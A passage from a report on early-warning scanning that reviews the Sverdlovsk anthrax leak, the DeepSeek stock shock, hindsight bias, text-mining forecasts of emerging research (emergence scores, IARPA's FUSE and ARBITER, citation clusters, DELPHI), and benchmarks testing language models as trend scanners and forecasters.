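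The question was settled only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief in 1979, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992 and let Meselson's team in. Autopsy slides showed signs of inhaled anthrax. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site, in line with the wind shortly before the outbreak. Livestock had died farther along the same line. Maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in an exhaust vent at the site.

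The American analysts had been right about the leak, but because people kept dying for nearly two months, they had wrongly assumed that contaminated meat caused the later deaths. Researchers later rediscovered studies from the 1950s showing that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms. Experts still disagreed about the amount released. Meselson's team estimated a gram at most, which was compatible with defensive research, while American weapons specialists argued for pounds.

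Sverdlovsk exposed one site, but most of what outsiders learned about the whole programme came from people who had worked in it. In October 1989 the director of a major institute, later named by The Spectator (1993) as Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat now known as Ken Alibek, also defected. Wampler and Blanton conclude from Alibek's account that even the Reagan administration's accusations had understated the problem. Defectors' knowledge also had gaps. A National Defense University paper notes that even Biopreparat managers lacked the clearance to know about high-level decisions. Claims about the programme's reach still conflict, and Leitenberg found no evidence for reports that it had germ warheads for intercontinental missiles.

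A modern news scanner would have picked up the Frankfurt newspaper's report, but only about six months after the outbreak, roughly when the CIA heard the rumour anyway. It could have helped more by searching stored satellite images for roadblocks and decontamination trucks in the spring of 1979, before any émigré talked. Open sources would have shown a scanner little of the programme itself except civilian-looking research institutes during the eighteen years between the decision to expand and Pasechnik's defection.

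### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, by contrast, hid very little. Through 2024 the company, owned by the founders of a Chinese hedge fund, released models that anyone could download and technical reports on how it had built them. On 27 January 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion of its value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company in American stock-market history. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips if DeepSeek could build a leading model so cheaply.

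| Date | What DeepSeek published | Time before the fall |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | A cheaper method of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), in its *DeepSeekMath* paper | nearly 12 months |
| May 2024 | The V2 model, which cost 42.5% less to train than the company's previous large model | nearly 9 months |
| 20 November 2024 | A preview of a reasoning model, R1-Lite | 68 days |
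| 26 December 2024 | The V3 model, with a stated training cost of $5.576 million | 32 days |
| 20 January 2025 | The R1 reasoning model, roughly level with OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests | 7 days |

These reports were public, and specialists read them. On the day V3 was released, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, remarked publicly on how small the budget was. In van Veen and Ortt's terms, this was a strong signal to AI researchers and a weak one to most investors.

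The reports also left room for doubt. DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The V3 report stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but much of the later commentary treated it as the model's full cost. Costs had also been falling across the industry, and Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that V3 was roughly in line with that trend. If so, DeepSeek surprised investors without departing from the trend. Cheaper AI might also increase demand for chips, and Nvidia's shares regained about 9% the next day.

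This warning sign would have been the easiest of the four for a scanner to detect. A month before the crash, a language model given the V3 report would very probably have confirmed, if asked, that the stated training cost was far below that of comparable models. But someone would have had to ask, and nobody could have predicted the crash from the answer. DeepSeek published nothing of great technical importance between 20 and 27 January, but its app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart and far more people started paying attention.

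### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Each of these accounts describes a few signs out of a great many, chosen by writers who knew which ones had mattered. The CIA reviewer quotes Wohlstetter's remark that it is much easier to tell which signals mattered after the event. Zarate and Sokolski quote a stronger version, that the evidence available in December 1941 gave good support to all the wrong interpretations.

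The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in 1975. Participants read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred, and they rated it as more likely, given the description, than participants who did not know how the war had ended. People writing the history of a disaster also know the outcome. One partial remedy is to give analysts the full set of documents from before the event without telling them what happened. A backtest does the same with software.

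Selection bias is a separate problem that better memory would not fix. Historians study Pearl Harbor because the attack happened, and they seldom study the weeks when a fleet went quiet and nothing followed. Their cases can therefore indicate roughly how often disasters have warning signs, but not how often the same signs appear without a disaster, which is what a scanner's false alarms depend on.

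The Sverdlovsk case is worth comparing with the "yellow rain" accusations. In February 1982 a CIA estimate concluded that the Soviet Union had developed toxins that its allies were using in Southeast Asia, in attacks that had killed thousands. Investigators, including Meselson, eventually found the accusations unsubstantiated. Meselson's demand for better evidence looks much more reasonable in light of this case than it does from Sverdlovsk alone, which may suggest that sceptics should have trusted the intelligence agencies. There are also cases to compare with DeepSeek's, since Alibaba and others released capable, cheap models in 2024 and no crash followed.

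Even a biased selection of cases can show where scanning could not have helped because the evidence was not in any source a scanner could have read.

### Poor collection, poor analysis or failure to act

Scholars of intelligence disagree about which part of the process usually fails. The answer matters to a government deciding whether to pay for a scanner, because a scanner mainly improves collection and the first stage of analysis.

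In *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor* (1991), David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, attributed the failure to intelligence collection. He argued that no intercept had ever mentioned an attack on the base, so analysts had nothing to find. Ariel Levite's *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) made a similar case by comparing Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers learned the target in advance and the navy was waiting.

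Wohlstetter puts more weight on analysis, as does Northridge, whose CIA article *Pearl Harbor* blames national stereotypes and wishful thinking. The two sides can disagree about the same message. In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor, zone by zone, and American codebreakers translated the request in October. It now looks like preparation for a bombing raid, but Japan was also collecting information on ships in other ports, and few officials thought this request remarkable.

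Others hold leaders responsible. Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the people who received the intelligence most often made the worst mistakes in the best-known failures. Thomas Schelling's foreword to Wohlstetter's book, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), describes how this happens. Everyone assumes somebody else is dealing with the danger, internal disagreements delay decisions, and people hold back until they are certain the critical moment has come, when it is usually too late to do much.

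No single explanation fits all four cases. Kahn seems right that nobody had direct evidence that Pearl Harbor was the target, but Blum and Paté-Cornell show that even a small probability of attack could have justified an alert, if their cost estimates are roughly right. In the Soviet case, the main failure was in collecting evidence, and only insiders could make up for it. The evidence about DeepSeek was easy to collect but hard to interpret. A scanner is therefore most useful when the evidence is public or already on file but nobody has connected it to the danger.

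Even with good evidence, governments could not always stop a weapons programme. After Pasechnik defected, the American and British governments had a senior insider's account of the Soviet programme. According to Leitenberg, their leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success.

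## Text mining tested on past papers and patents

Unlike historical cases, a backtest can show how many false alarms a program raises, because the program rates every topic in a collection of past papers or patents, including the many that led nowhere. But nearly all these tests check only whether a topic grew or a paper became influential, because software can measure that and nobody has a long list of topics that turned out to be dangerous.

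### Scoring a new topic

Some programs count how many documents use a given term, such as "big data", each year. Others track clusters of papers linked by citations. In *Tracking and Predicting Growth Areas in Science*, Small (2005) grouped papers that later papers often cited together, and explored whether the age of a cluster's most cited papers could help predict its growth.

Whichever unit they track, most programs look for the same few properties. A topic should be new, it should be growing, more than one group should be working on it, and it should last. The last condition is meant to exclude topics like cold fusion, the claim of nuclear fusion at room temperature that set off a rush of research in 1989 and soon lost most scientists' interest. Porter, Garner and colleagues, in *Emergence Scoring to Identify Frontier R&D Topics and Key Players*, turned these properties into a score that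 an analyst can calculate from the search results of a single database:

1. Search for a field, such as a type of solar cell, and download ten years of titles and abstracts. The first three years are the base period and the other seven are the active period.
2. Extract the noun phrases and merge variants of the same phrase. In a set of records on big data, this step cut 197,960 phrases to 22,425.
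3. Keep a phrase only if it appears in at least seven records and in at least three different years, if at least twice as many records contain it in the active period as in the base period, if it appears in fewer than 15% of the base-period records, and if more than one group of authors uses it.
4. Give each remaining phrase a score for growth.
5. Treat phrases that score above 1.77 as emergent. Porter and colleagues settled on this cut-off after trying the method on several fields.

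The score in step 4 combines three measures of growth. Let c be the number of records that contain the phrase in a given year and N the number of all records in the field that year, with subscripts for the seven years of the active period:

- long trend = (c₅ + c₆ + c₇)/(√N₅ + √N₆ + √N₇) − (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)/(√N₁ + √N₂ + √N₃)
- recent trend = 10 × [(c₆ + c₇)/(√N₆ + √N₇) − (c₄ + c₅)/(√N₄ + √N₅)]
- slope = 10 × (c₇/√N₇ − c₄/√N₄)/3
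- score = 2 × long trend + recent trend + slope

Suppose a field produces 400 records a year, and a phrase appears in 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 of them in successive years of the active period. The long trend is 0.43, the recent trend 4.5 and the slope 2.33, so the score is 7.7 and the phrase easily passes. The last four years account for 6.8 of that score.

The students' preprint on replay schedules would fail at step 3, because it is one record in one year. Even if a dozen other groups took up the idea immediately, the phrase could not pass until the third calendar year in which it appeared. That rule filters out fads, but the delay is far too long for a warning of an intelligence explosion.

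Porter and colleagues tested the score by checking how often the phrases appeared in the three years after the ten-year period. The table compares phrases that scored above 2 with phrases that scored below zero, and the growth figures are calculated from their averages.

| Field | Score above 2: average records per phrase, last three years → next three | Growth | Score below 0: same comparison | Growth |
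|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big data | 120.9 → 208.7 | ×1.7 | 10.7 → 16.0 | ×1.5 |
| Dye-sensitised solar cells | 48.2 → 149.7 | ×3.1 | 14.5 → 37.1 | ×2.6 |
| Non-linear programming | 13.8 → 15.8 | ×1.1 | 3.5 → 4.7 | ×1.3 |

The high-scoring phrases went on to appear in far more records than the others, which Porter and colleagues count as support for the method. But those phrases were already far more common before the test began. They grew only a little faster than the others in two of the fields, and in non-linear programming the low-scoring phrases grew faster. The researchers accept that they are probably tracking prominence rather than emergence. The ten highest scorers in non-linear programming also include empty phrases such as "novel approach" and "model results".

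How the software cleans and merges variants also strongly affects which phrases pass, so Porter and colleagues put more trust in a second use of the scores, finding the organisations that publish most on the high-scoring phrases. This would be a good way to watch AI companies if they published their most important work.

### FUSE and its ARBITER system

Much of this research grew out of FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition), a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. According to IARPA's summary page, *FUSE*, the call for proposals went out in September 2010, and the programme's central hypothesis was that new technologies leave detectable traces in public papers and patents. IARPA wanted software that could scan this literature in English and Chinese, nominate emerging topics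 and supply evidence for each.

FUSE ran from 2011 to 2017 and supported four teams. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) write in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* that the programme's hardest problem was deciding what counted as success. Murdick was its first manager. The teams tried comparing the software's rankings with experts' opinions, and later with how often people went on to use each term. Topics with only a few papers produced wild growth rates, results depended on the threshold researchers chose for "emerging", and information from after the forecast date leaked into the training data.

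IARPA eventually borrowed a standard from weather forecasting. When forecasters predict a major storm three days ahead, they are right about one time in three, and they miss about half of the storms that do occur. The critical success index combines the two kinds of error:

critical success index = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

A forecaster who predicts 50 of 100 storms and raises 100 false alarms has an index of 25%. FUSE adopted 25% as its benchmark for forecasts of research growth three years ahead. The index leaves out the harmless topics that a scanner correctly ignores, so a program can't raise its score by dismissing thousands of them.

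One of the systems was ARBITER, built by the defence company BAE Systems. Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues explain how it works and test it on patents in *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*. The program first extracts technical terms, along with the people, organisations and documents connected to them. It then calculates more than 200 indicators. Many are plain counts, such as the number of inventors who use a term each year. Others depend on language. The phrase "we used [term] for" suggests that a technology is mature enough to use, while a sentence that contrasts a term with existing work suggests an early stage.

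Most indicators are series of yearly values. ARBITER reduces each series to a slope, an average growth rate or a three-year total, and feeds 30 to 50 of the results into a Bayesian network. The network models how the indicators depend on the term's future growth and on one another. It revises the probability of every possible level of growth as ARBITER enters each indicator's value. ARBITER predicts that a term will become prominent if the forecast exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set with a search program that balanced recall against precision.

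Babko-Malaya and colleagues tested the system by giving it documents up to a certain year and comparing its forecasts with the use of each term three years later. For English patents, recall was 0.49 and precision 0.52. (The paper prints "recall of 0.49 and 0.52", but the second figure is evidently precision, because the next sentence compares it with precision for Chinese patents.) For Chinese patents, recall was 0.47 and precision 0.61. The researchers attribute the higher precision to the larger share of Chinese terms that became prominent. The critical success indices are about 34% for English patents and 36% for Chinese patents, both well above the benchmark.

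The best predictor of a term's future growth was the number of patents or inventors already using it, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order). The language indicators mostly had correlations between 0.1 and 0.4. Some of them, especially statements about a technology's practical value, slightly improved predictions even after the researchers controlled for earlier use, but an inventor's citation record did not improve them at all.

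This is a problem for anyone who wants advance notice of a discontinuity, which by definition departs from the earlier trend. The indicators were also better at predicting whether a term's use would rise than at predicting the size of the rise. Correlations for the momentum indicators were mostly around 0.5 for whether use would rise and 0.2 for the size of the rise, which is what a government worried about a sudden jump in AI capabilities needs to know.

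A combined score can hide a weak signal, as it did when Babko-Malaya and colleagues scored ten computer-science terms using data up to 2007. "RFID antenna" scored highest at 0.60, followed by "instant messaging" at 0.47. "Quantum computing" scored zero, a prediction of no growth by 2010, because the term had hardly appeared in patents. That may have been a sound three-year forecast, but quantum computing ranked first of the ten on one of the individual indicators, the number of inventors who described the term as an invention.

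### Forecasting the growth of research communities

A single term is an unreliable way to track a field, because researchers rename things. Klavans and colleagues instead used citation links to sort tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 clusters, each roughly representing a community working on one problem. They called a cluster's growth exceptional if its share of the world's papers rose by more than 8% a year from the year of its last peak to a date three years ahead. A cluster recovering from a dip therefore had to regain its earlier peak share before any growth counted.

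For a cluster at its peak, growth of 8% a year compounds to 26% over three years. That threshold is sensible for a research funder but far below what would count as a discontinuity.

The forecast used four indicators: how recently the cluster had peaked, how old its papers were, whether its authors had begun to cite newer work, and how many of its papers were in leading journals. Cluster size added almost nothing to the forecast. Of the clusters at their peak in 2013 with at least 20 papers that year, 18% went on to exceptional growth. Of those more than five years past their peak, only 4 out of 13,150 did. Revivals of dormant subjects are evidently rare, but this method would miss nearly all of them.

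The results for forecasts from 2014 varied by field:

| Field | Clusters with 20 or more papers | Share with exceptional growth | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 3,261 | 5.3% | 43% | 65% |
| Medicine | 5,466 | 2.1% | 35% | 51% |
| Infectious disease | 971 | 2.2% | 31% | 43% |
| Politics, law, economics and management | 4,473 | 3.5% | 20% | 30% |

Six of the nine fields met the FUSE benchmark, including computing and medicine, while infectious disease narrowly missed it. Eight of the ten highest-scoring computing clusters did grow exceptionally, including the internet of things, at 55% a year, and software-defined networks, at 46%.

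The test was easier than live forecasting, though. Klavans and colleagues had chosen the weights of the four indicators to fit the growth of clusters after 2013 and 2014, so they were partly testing the model on data it had already fitted. They also set the number of clusters to flag at one and a half times the number that actually grew, which a live forecaster couldn't know in advance. And they left out clusters with fewer than 20 papers a year. With those included, the forecasts missed the benchmark in every year. This matters a good deal for a scanner because its targets start small.

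Boyack and Klavans (2022), in *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"*, later released 81 indicators for 20,747 communities and extended the backtest's forecasts from three years to four. A further study of 20,747 communities raised accuracy from 32.2 to 39.6, almost certainly measured by the critical success index, in per cent, which these researchers had adopted from FUSE. The study smoothed the indicators' yearly values and made separate forecasts in each of 26 fields, using the two indicators out of 123 that worked best in that field. If the researchers still flagged one and a half times as many communities as grew, recall rose from about 61% to 71% and precision from about 41% to 47%. Choosing the best two of 123 indicators separately for each field makes it easier to fit chance patterns in one period, so some of that gain might disappear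 in another.

A similar four-indicator model faced a harder test in live use, in the public Map of Science run by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, only about 10% of the clusters that the model flagged went on to grow at the required rate. In ETO's later training data, just under 9% of all clusters grew that fast. If the share was similar among the clusters the old model assessed, its flags were hardly better than random picks.

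The method reached 10% in actual use, compared with 30% to 45% for most fields in the backtest. This gap is the best available evidence of how much a backtest can overstate a method's performance, though the pandemic's disruption of scientific publishing may explain part of it.

By 2026 ETO had replaced the model with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, and ETO reports a large improvement. It trained the network on 80% of the clusters and tested it on the other 20%, but both groups came from the same forecast years, 2015 to 2022. The test can therefore show whether the network works on new clusters, but not whether it works in a new period, which is where the old model may have gone wrong. The forecasts for 2026 to 2028 will show whether it does, but they can't be checked until 2029.

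Clustering also works poorly for entirely new subjects. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the system assigns new papers to existing clusters roughly every month but does not regularly create clusters. ETO last rebuilt them all in 2025, and each rebuild dissolves any cluster of fewer than 50 papers. A new subject therefore starts out inside an older one. Science sometimes develops this way too. Klavans and colleagues note that when physicists found a scalable way to make graphene in 2004, researchers already working on graphite and carbon nanotubes took it up, and separate communities for its applications formed only later. Someone watching the clusters would have seen an old subject growing but would still have had to find out why.

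The same thing may have happened with language models. Using data up to 2018, Klavans and colleagues listed their top ten forecasts for AI applications, including image captioning, hate speech detection and generative adversarial networks (pairs of programs trained against each other to produce realistic images). None of the ten was named after large language models, but the cluster on word embedding, a way of turning words into lists of numbers, probably included forerunners of these models among its 1,831 papers from 2018. An analyst with the list would have been looking in roughly the right place, but would have had to search through many papers to find them.

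### Picking out influential papers

DELPHI, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), rates individual papers, so it could in principle pick the important one from such a cluster. In *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research*, Weis and Jacobson (2021) built a network of papers, authors, institutions and journals from 42 life-science journals, covering 1980 to 2019. The program learned which patterns in the first years after a paper's publication preceded high impact at five years. High impact meant ranking in the top 5% on a measure of how central a paper is to the network, adjusted for the paper's age.

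The best-known result comes from a blinded test of DELPHI on 20 seminal biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014. DELPHI identified 19 of the 20, according to the abstract of the DELPHI paper and Times Higher Education's *Artificial intelligence tool predicts 'seminal' research* (2021). MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research* wrongly reported that it identified all the pioneering papers on the experts' list.

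Recall of 95% is impressive, although with only 20 cases the 95% interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. But DELPHI's target was large. It was 5% of a collection that Times Higher Education put at almost 1.7 million papers, which is about 85,000 papers, or some 2,000 a year. If DELPHI flagged about that many, a reader would have had to find each seminal paper among thousands of others.

DELPHI finds the highest-impact papers more accurately than simple citation counts do. Selecting papers by their citations two years after publication would give about 40% false positives, and DELPHI roughly halves that rate. It also found 60% of what MIT News calls "hidden gems", papers that a citation threshold would have missed, some of them within a year of publication.

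How early that is depends on who needs the warning. Weis and Jacobson listed some 50 papers from 2018 that the program predicted would have a high impact. Two-thirds of them already had more than 100 citations by 2019, and one had 1,040. These were strong signals to biologists, though perhaps still weak ones to a ministry. All of the papers had appeared in established journals, and the collection would not have included a preprint by two graduate students.

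*Forecasting high-impact research topics* (2024) describes an attempt to predict the impact of research before anyone has written the paper. The researchers built a network of scientific concepts from more than 21 million papers and predicted which pairs of concepts would have a high impact if scientists studied them together for the first time. In most of their tests, the area under the ROC curve was above 0.9. That figure does not by itself show how many of the program's suggestions would be worth reading.

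### Popularity and danger

All these methods measure popularity, which is the main objection to them. A topic can grow quickly because it is harmless and useful, like wireless charging for electric vehicles, which was among the correct forecasts from 2014. A dangerous result can sit in a single paper that hardly anyone cites, or in no paper at all if its discoverers keep it secret. A growth score would also have been useless to Flyorov, who drew his conclusion from the fact that papers had stopped appearing.

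IARPA intended FUSE to reduce the labour of scanning by nominating technical areas for experts to examine in depth. It never meant the software to judge danger. Other users have taken the same approach. *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* (Probasco and Schoeberl, 2024) presents research clusters as an aid to planning, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre uses text mining of scientific papers as a starting point for its reports on weak signals.

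This is a convincing defence of the software's false alarms. Reading about a cluster takes little time, so by the cost-loss rule even a 10% chance that it will take off can justify a look. The workload is also manageable for a government. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the growth forecast to its whole map of science and flagged 4,187 clusters, 597 of which had a substantial share of AI papers. A team of ten, each reading about one cluster per working day, could get through those 597 in a few months. A list of all the AI clusters that had recently grown by 8% a year would have been seven times as long.

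The defence is much weaker on misses, because experts who examine only what the software nominates will not see a dangerous topic that is small, secret or slow to grow. None of these studies shows whether many dangerous topics are like that. A researcher could find out by listing developments that specialists now consider hazardous, running the software on data from before each became well known, and recording how many it nominates and how early.

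Growth would also be a weak clue to danger even if the two usually went together. In the 2014 backtest, the model flagged 65% of the computing clusters that were about to grow and about 5% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of about 14. That ratio is enough to make the flags useful when one cluster in 19 is about to grow. If the model detected dangerous items equally well, but only one item in 520,000 was dangerous, as in the earlier scanner example, only about one flag in 38,000 would identify a dangerous item.

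The forecasts are more useful for spotting broad, gradual shifts of effort within AI research. Klavans and colleagues think they work best three to four years ahead. Publication delays make forecasts of less than two years unreliable, and beyond five years the communities change too much. A ministry deciding which specialists to hire could work with that range. If a method appears in a preprint in January and goes into a company's new model in June, a person or another kind of software has to judge the paper's content before there is any growth to measure.

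## Language models tested as scanners

A language model can assess a single document by its meaning, even if no other paper on the subject exists. Given the full text of the students' preprint on replay schedules, it could pick out the important table and explain why the result matters. It can also process languages the analyst cannot read. Miles and colleagues report that the UK Health Security Agency has used language models on news from GDELT, a database of media reports in more than 100 languages. The models removed duplicates and extracted the disease, place and time each report described. In 2018 a team at the agency spent half of each day searching nearly a hundred online sources by hand. Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes, also uses language models to sift news.

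In April 2024, Miles and colleagues tried out the chatbot Copilot as an adviser by asking what types of weak signal can give early warning of disease outbreaks. It listed eight, including drug sales, school absences and bird die-offs. It gave nearly the same list when asked for signs that a disease would spread beyond the first outbreak. They also asked whether reports of bird flu causing conjunctivitis in cattle were a weak signal for human health. Copilot didn't answer directly but set out possible risks and precautions. When they asked about a more ambiguous signal, a rise in internet searches for conjunctivitis, it began with innocent explanations. These exchanges illustrate what an analyst can ask, but nobody scored the answers, so they don't show how often a chatbot is right.

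A scanner could use a language model for three jobs: finding relevant items in a large collection, naming developments that nobody has listed yet, and judging how likely a named development is. A model may do one of these well and another badly, so each job needs its own test.

### Finding relevant items

Schmidt and colleagues tested a small OpenAI model on the first job by adding it to AIDOC, their document sorter, along with a conventional classifier that learned from the analyst's labels. One person wrote each scan's prompt from a template without testing it first. Across 16 collections, average specificity at 95% recall rose from 51% to 60%.

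The gain varied widely. In a set of 677 funding calls on women's health, five of which were relevant, an analyst would have reached the last relevant one after reading 8% of the sorted list instead of 39%. But specificity fell in four collections, by 16 percentage points in the worst case.

For the quantum news, specificity rose from 5% with the basic version to 42% with the new one. Some of that gain may come from the new version processing whole articles instead of shortened ones. Schmidt and colleagues then stopped counting articles about distant or speculative uses of quantum technology as relevant, and specificity rose to 63%. The vaguest articles had caused most of the errors, which is discouraging because they are the closest to weak signals.

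An analyst on a live scan also has to decide when to stop reading without knowing the recall so far. The researchers tested a statistical rule that uses the order in which relevant and irrelevant documents have appeared to estimate whether recall has probably reached 95%. At its standard setting, the rule met that target on average in every collection and saved 20% of the reading, compared with about half for someone who knew exactly when to stop.

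Such savings are useful in a scan of a few thousand documents. For the hypothetical scanner with 520,000 items a year, a specificity of 60% would still leave about 208,000 harmless items to read. Larger models and better prompts would probably do better, but the improvement would have to be very large to make that workload manageable.

### Naming early signals

*BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a backtest of the second job. It used 25 AI topics that were well established by 2024, such as large language models, from a list by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Seven systems were given the name of each topic and asked for its weak signals from 2019 to 2023. A correct answer was a research problem or method that was obscure early in that period and later became prominent within the topic.

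To draw up the correct answers, the researchers collected about 278,000 papers and used a language model to extract candidate signals from the abstracts. They then calculated each candidate's frequency, its share of the topic's papers in each year, leaving out survey articles. A candidate had to pass four tests:

1. **Growth.** From some starting year to 2023, its frequency fits a rising exponential curve.
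2. **Confirmation.** Its frequency in 2024 is at least 1.2 times its highest level in any year from 2019 to 2023.
3. **Persistence.** A problem's frequency in 2023 is at least 80% of its peak since the starting year. A method's frequency never falls by more than a fifth from one year to the next, except after a year with no more than one paper.
4. **Obscurity.** Before the starting year, its frequency never exceeded the level of the starting year or 60% of the 2023 level, whichever is higher.

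Of the 133,426 candidates, 125 passed. Two of the researchers checked these by hand and kept 66 as valid signals, which covered 18 of the 25 topics.

One of the 66 signals is retrieval-augmented language models, which look up documents before they produce an answer. With its 2023 frequency set to 1, the signal rose from 0.03 in 2019 to 0.17 in 2020, 0.25 in 2021 and 0.45 in 2022. In 2024 it reached 2.95, far above the required 1.2. However, the researchers measured 2024 differently, by counting papers that cited the signal's early papers, because an idea often changes its name as it matures. This is sensible, but a few heavily cited papers could make a signal appear to grow faster than it did. GPT-5.4 found this signal and called it "retrieval-augmented generation".

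Zhou and colleagues scored the systems mainly by F1, which combines the precision of a system's answers with their recall of the listed signals:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Another measure, coverage, was the share of listed signals among a system's ten most confident answers. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the matching and counted two phrases as a match only if they referred to the same specific research topic. Human judges gave broadly similar scores.

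| System | Access to papers | F1 | Coverage in ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 10.1% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50 retrieved papers | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| DR-Tulu-8B | Own searches | 6.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Own searches | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | None | 5.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 retrieved papers | 4.4% | 12.7% |

The F1 scores are low partly because the prompt asked for at least ten signals, while the average answer key contained only about two. A system that gave ten answers and found both signals would have a precision of 20% and an F1 of 33%. Coverage is a fairer measure, but the best system still found fewer than one signal in five.

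More searching helped only up to a point. Tongyi DeepResearch covered 6.6% of the signals without searching, 16.6% with three rounds of searching, and 18.2% with eight, but only 10.4% with no limit. Some of this variation may be chance, because only 30 answer lists contained any signals. But the best system did no searching, so a lack of documents was probably not the main problem.

GPT-5.4's wrong answers were often close to right ones. Zhou and colleagues call one kind of error topic drift. For trustworthy AI, the correct answers concerned people's trust in AI systems, but GPT-5.4 gave 13 answers about the systems themselves, such as whether their stated confidence is accurate. Other answers were too specific, naming variants of a single component where the correct answers were whole families of designs. Some used the right terms for a different idea. In other cases, the model found only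 part of a list. It found two of five problems with large language models, ranked tenth and eleventh among its answers. The three it missed included the detection of machine-generated text, which is clearly relevant to misuse.

A near miss might still help an analyst by leading them to the right group of papers. Two judges who had not seen the correct answers reviewed 100 of the systems' unmatched answers, and one found 57 plausible while the other found 49. The strict scores therefore probably understate how useful the systems would be.

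The researchers also tried BERTScore, a looser automatic measure that compares phrases by the vectors of their words, but it would have been worse. It rated "program-aided and code-interpreted reasoning" as closer to retrieval-augmented language models than the correct answer was. AIDOC ranks whole documents by their vectors, so it may confuse related ideas in the same way.

### Leaked knowledge and missing false alarms

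BackTrend could not fully keep later knowledge from the models. It removed papers published after 2023 from the search results, but this did not remove what the models using search had already learned in training. It could only instruct the models without search to ignore later events. GPT-5.4 was trained on text from after 2023, when retrieval-augmented generation was already widely known, so its correct answer is weak evidence of foresight. Zhou and colleagues point out that leakage would raise scores, so the true performance of the models without search may be even lower than their scores suggest.

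As a remedy, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) proposes asking models only about events that happen after their training ends. This works well for questions that resolve within months, such as whether Britain's next growth figure will beat the last one. It is much harder for weak signals, which may take five years to grow. Today's models would be obsolete before anybody could score them on today's signals. Researchers could test an old model that finished training before the signals grew, but they would learn little about current models.

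BackTrend also gives every system the name of a topic that did mature, which is a large hint. A live scanner would have to identify which topics will matter, and to warn of a catastrophe it would have to detect danger as well as growth.

The benchmark also leaves out the earliest signals. All 66 had appeared in at least two years before the cut-off. In the five topics where no candidate passed all four tests, between 86% and 92% of candidates had appeared in only one year, and at most 6% of those rose in 2024. One 2023 paper on a specialised kind of multimodal reasoning (reasoning that combines text with images or other data) had 18 papers citing it a year later. Zhou and colleagues excluded such cases because nothing in the publication record distinguished the few that would grow from the rest. The students' preprint would be one such case. A language model might be able to distinguish it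 by its content, and that would be the model's greatest advantage over counting, but BackTrend does not test this ability.

The benchmark also does not measure the false alarms a live scanner would produce, because its correct answers include only signals that grew. An unmatched answer may be a failed idea, a good idea that the list omits, or a vague description of a correct one. The seven topics without valid signals provide a crude check for false alarms. Every system named signals for all seven, averaging about six per list. However, the prompt asked for at least ten signals, which hardly encouraged systems to return none.

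One of those seven topics shows how hard it can be to define a false alarm. The topic is self-supervised learning (training without human labels) in convolutional networks, a type of image-recognition program. The number of its papers on contrastive pretraining, which trains a network by comparing examples, rose from one in 2019 to 65 in 2023. In 2024, only seven of the topic's 664 papers cited that work. An analyst in 2023 would reasonably have flagged the method, and the answer would have counted as wrong on BackTrend. But a research funder might have found the alert useful, because researchers had moved the method to another type of network rather than abandoning it.

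### Judging named developments

Some language model judgements only imitate expert opinion. Miles and colleagues asked Copilot to estimate how 100 experts would vote on the likely cause of future pandemics. Copilot predicted that a substantial minority would choose bacteria, whereas a real panel in Brazil overwhelmingly chose viruses. The comparison shows that a simulated panel can differ from a real one, but not which is right.

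Forecasts of specific events are easier to score, and researchers can avoid leakage by asking about events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench does this, according to the research group Epoch AI. It takes questions from statistical databases and from prediction markets and similar platforms, and compares AI systems with the public and with superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

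The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led AI by 0.017 on the Brier score and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. Several systems had caught up by July, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, though the difference in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance.

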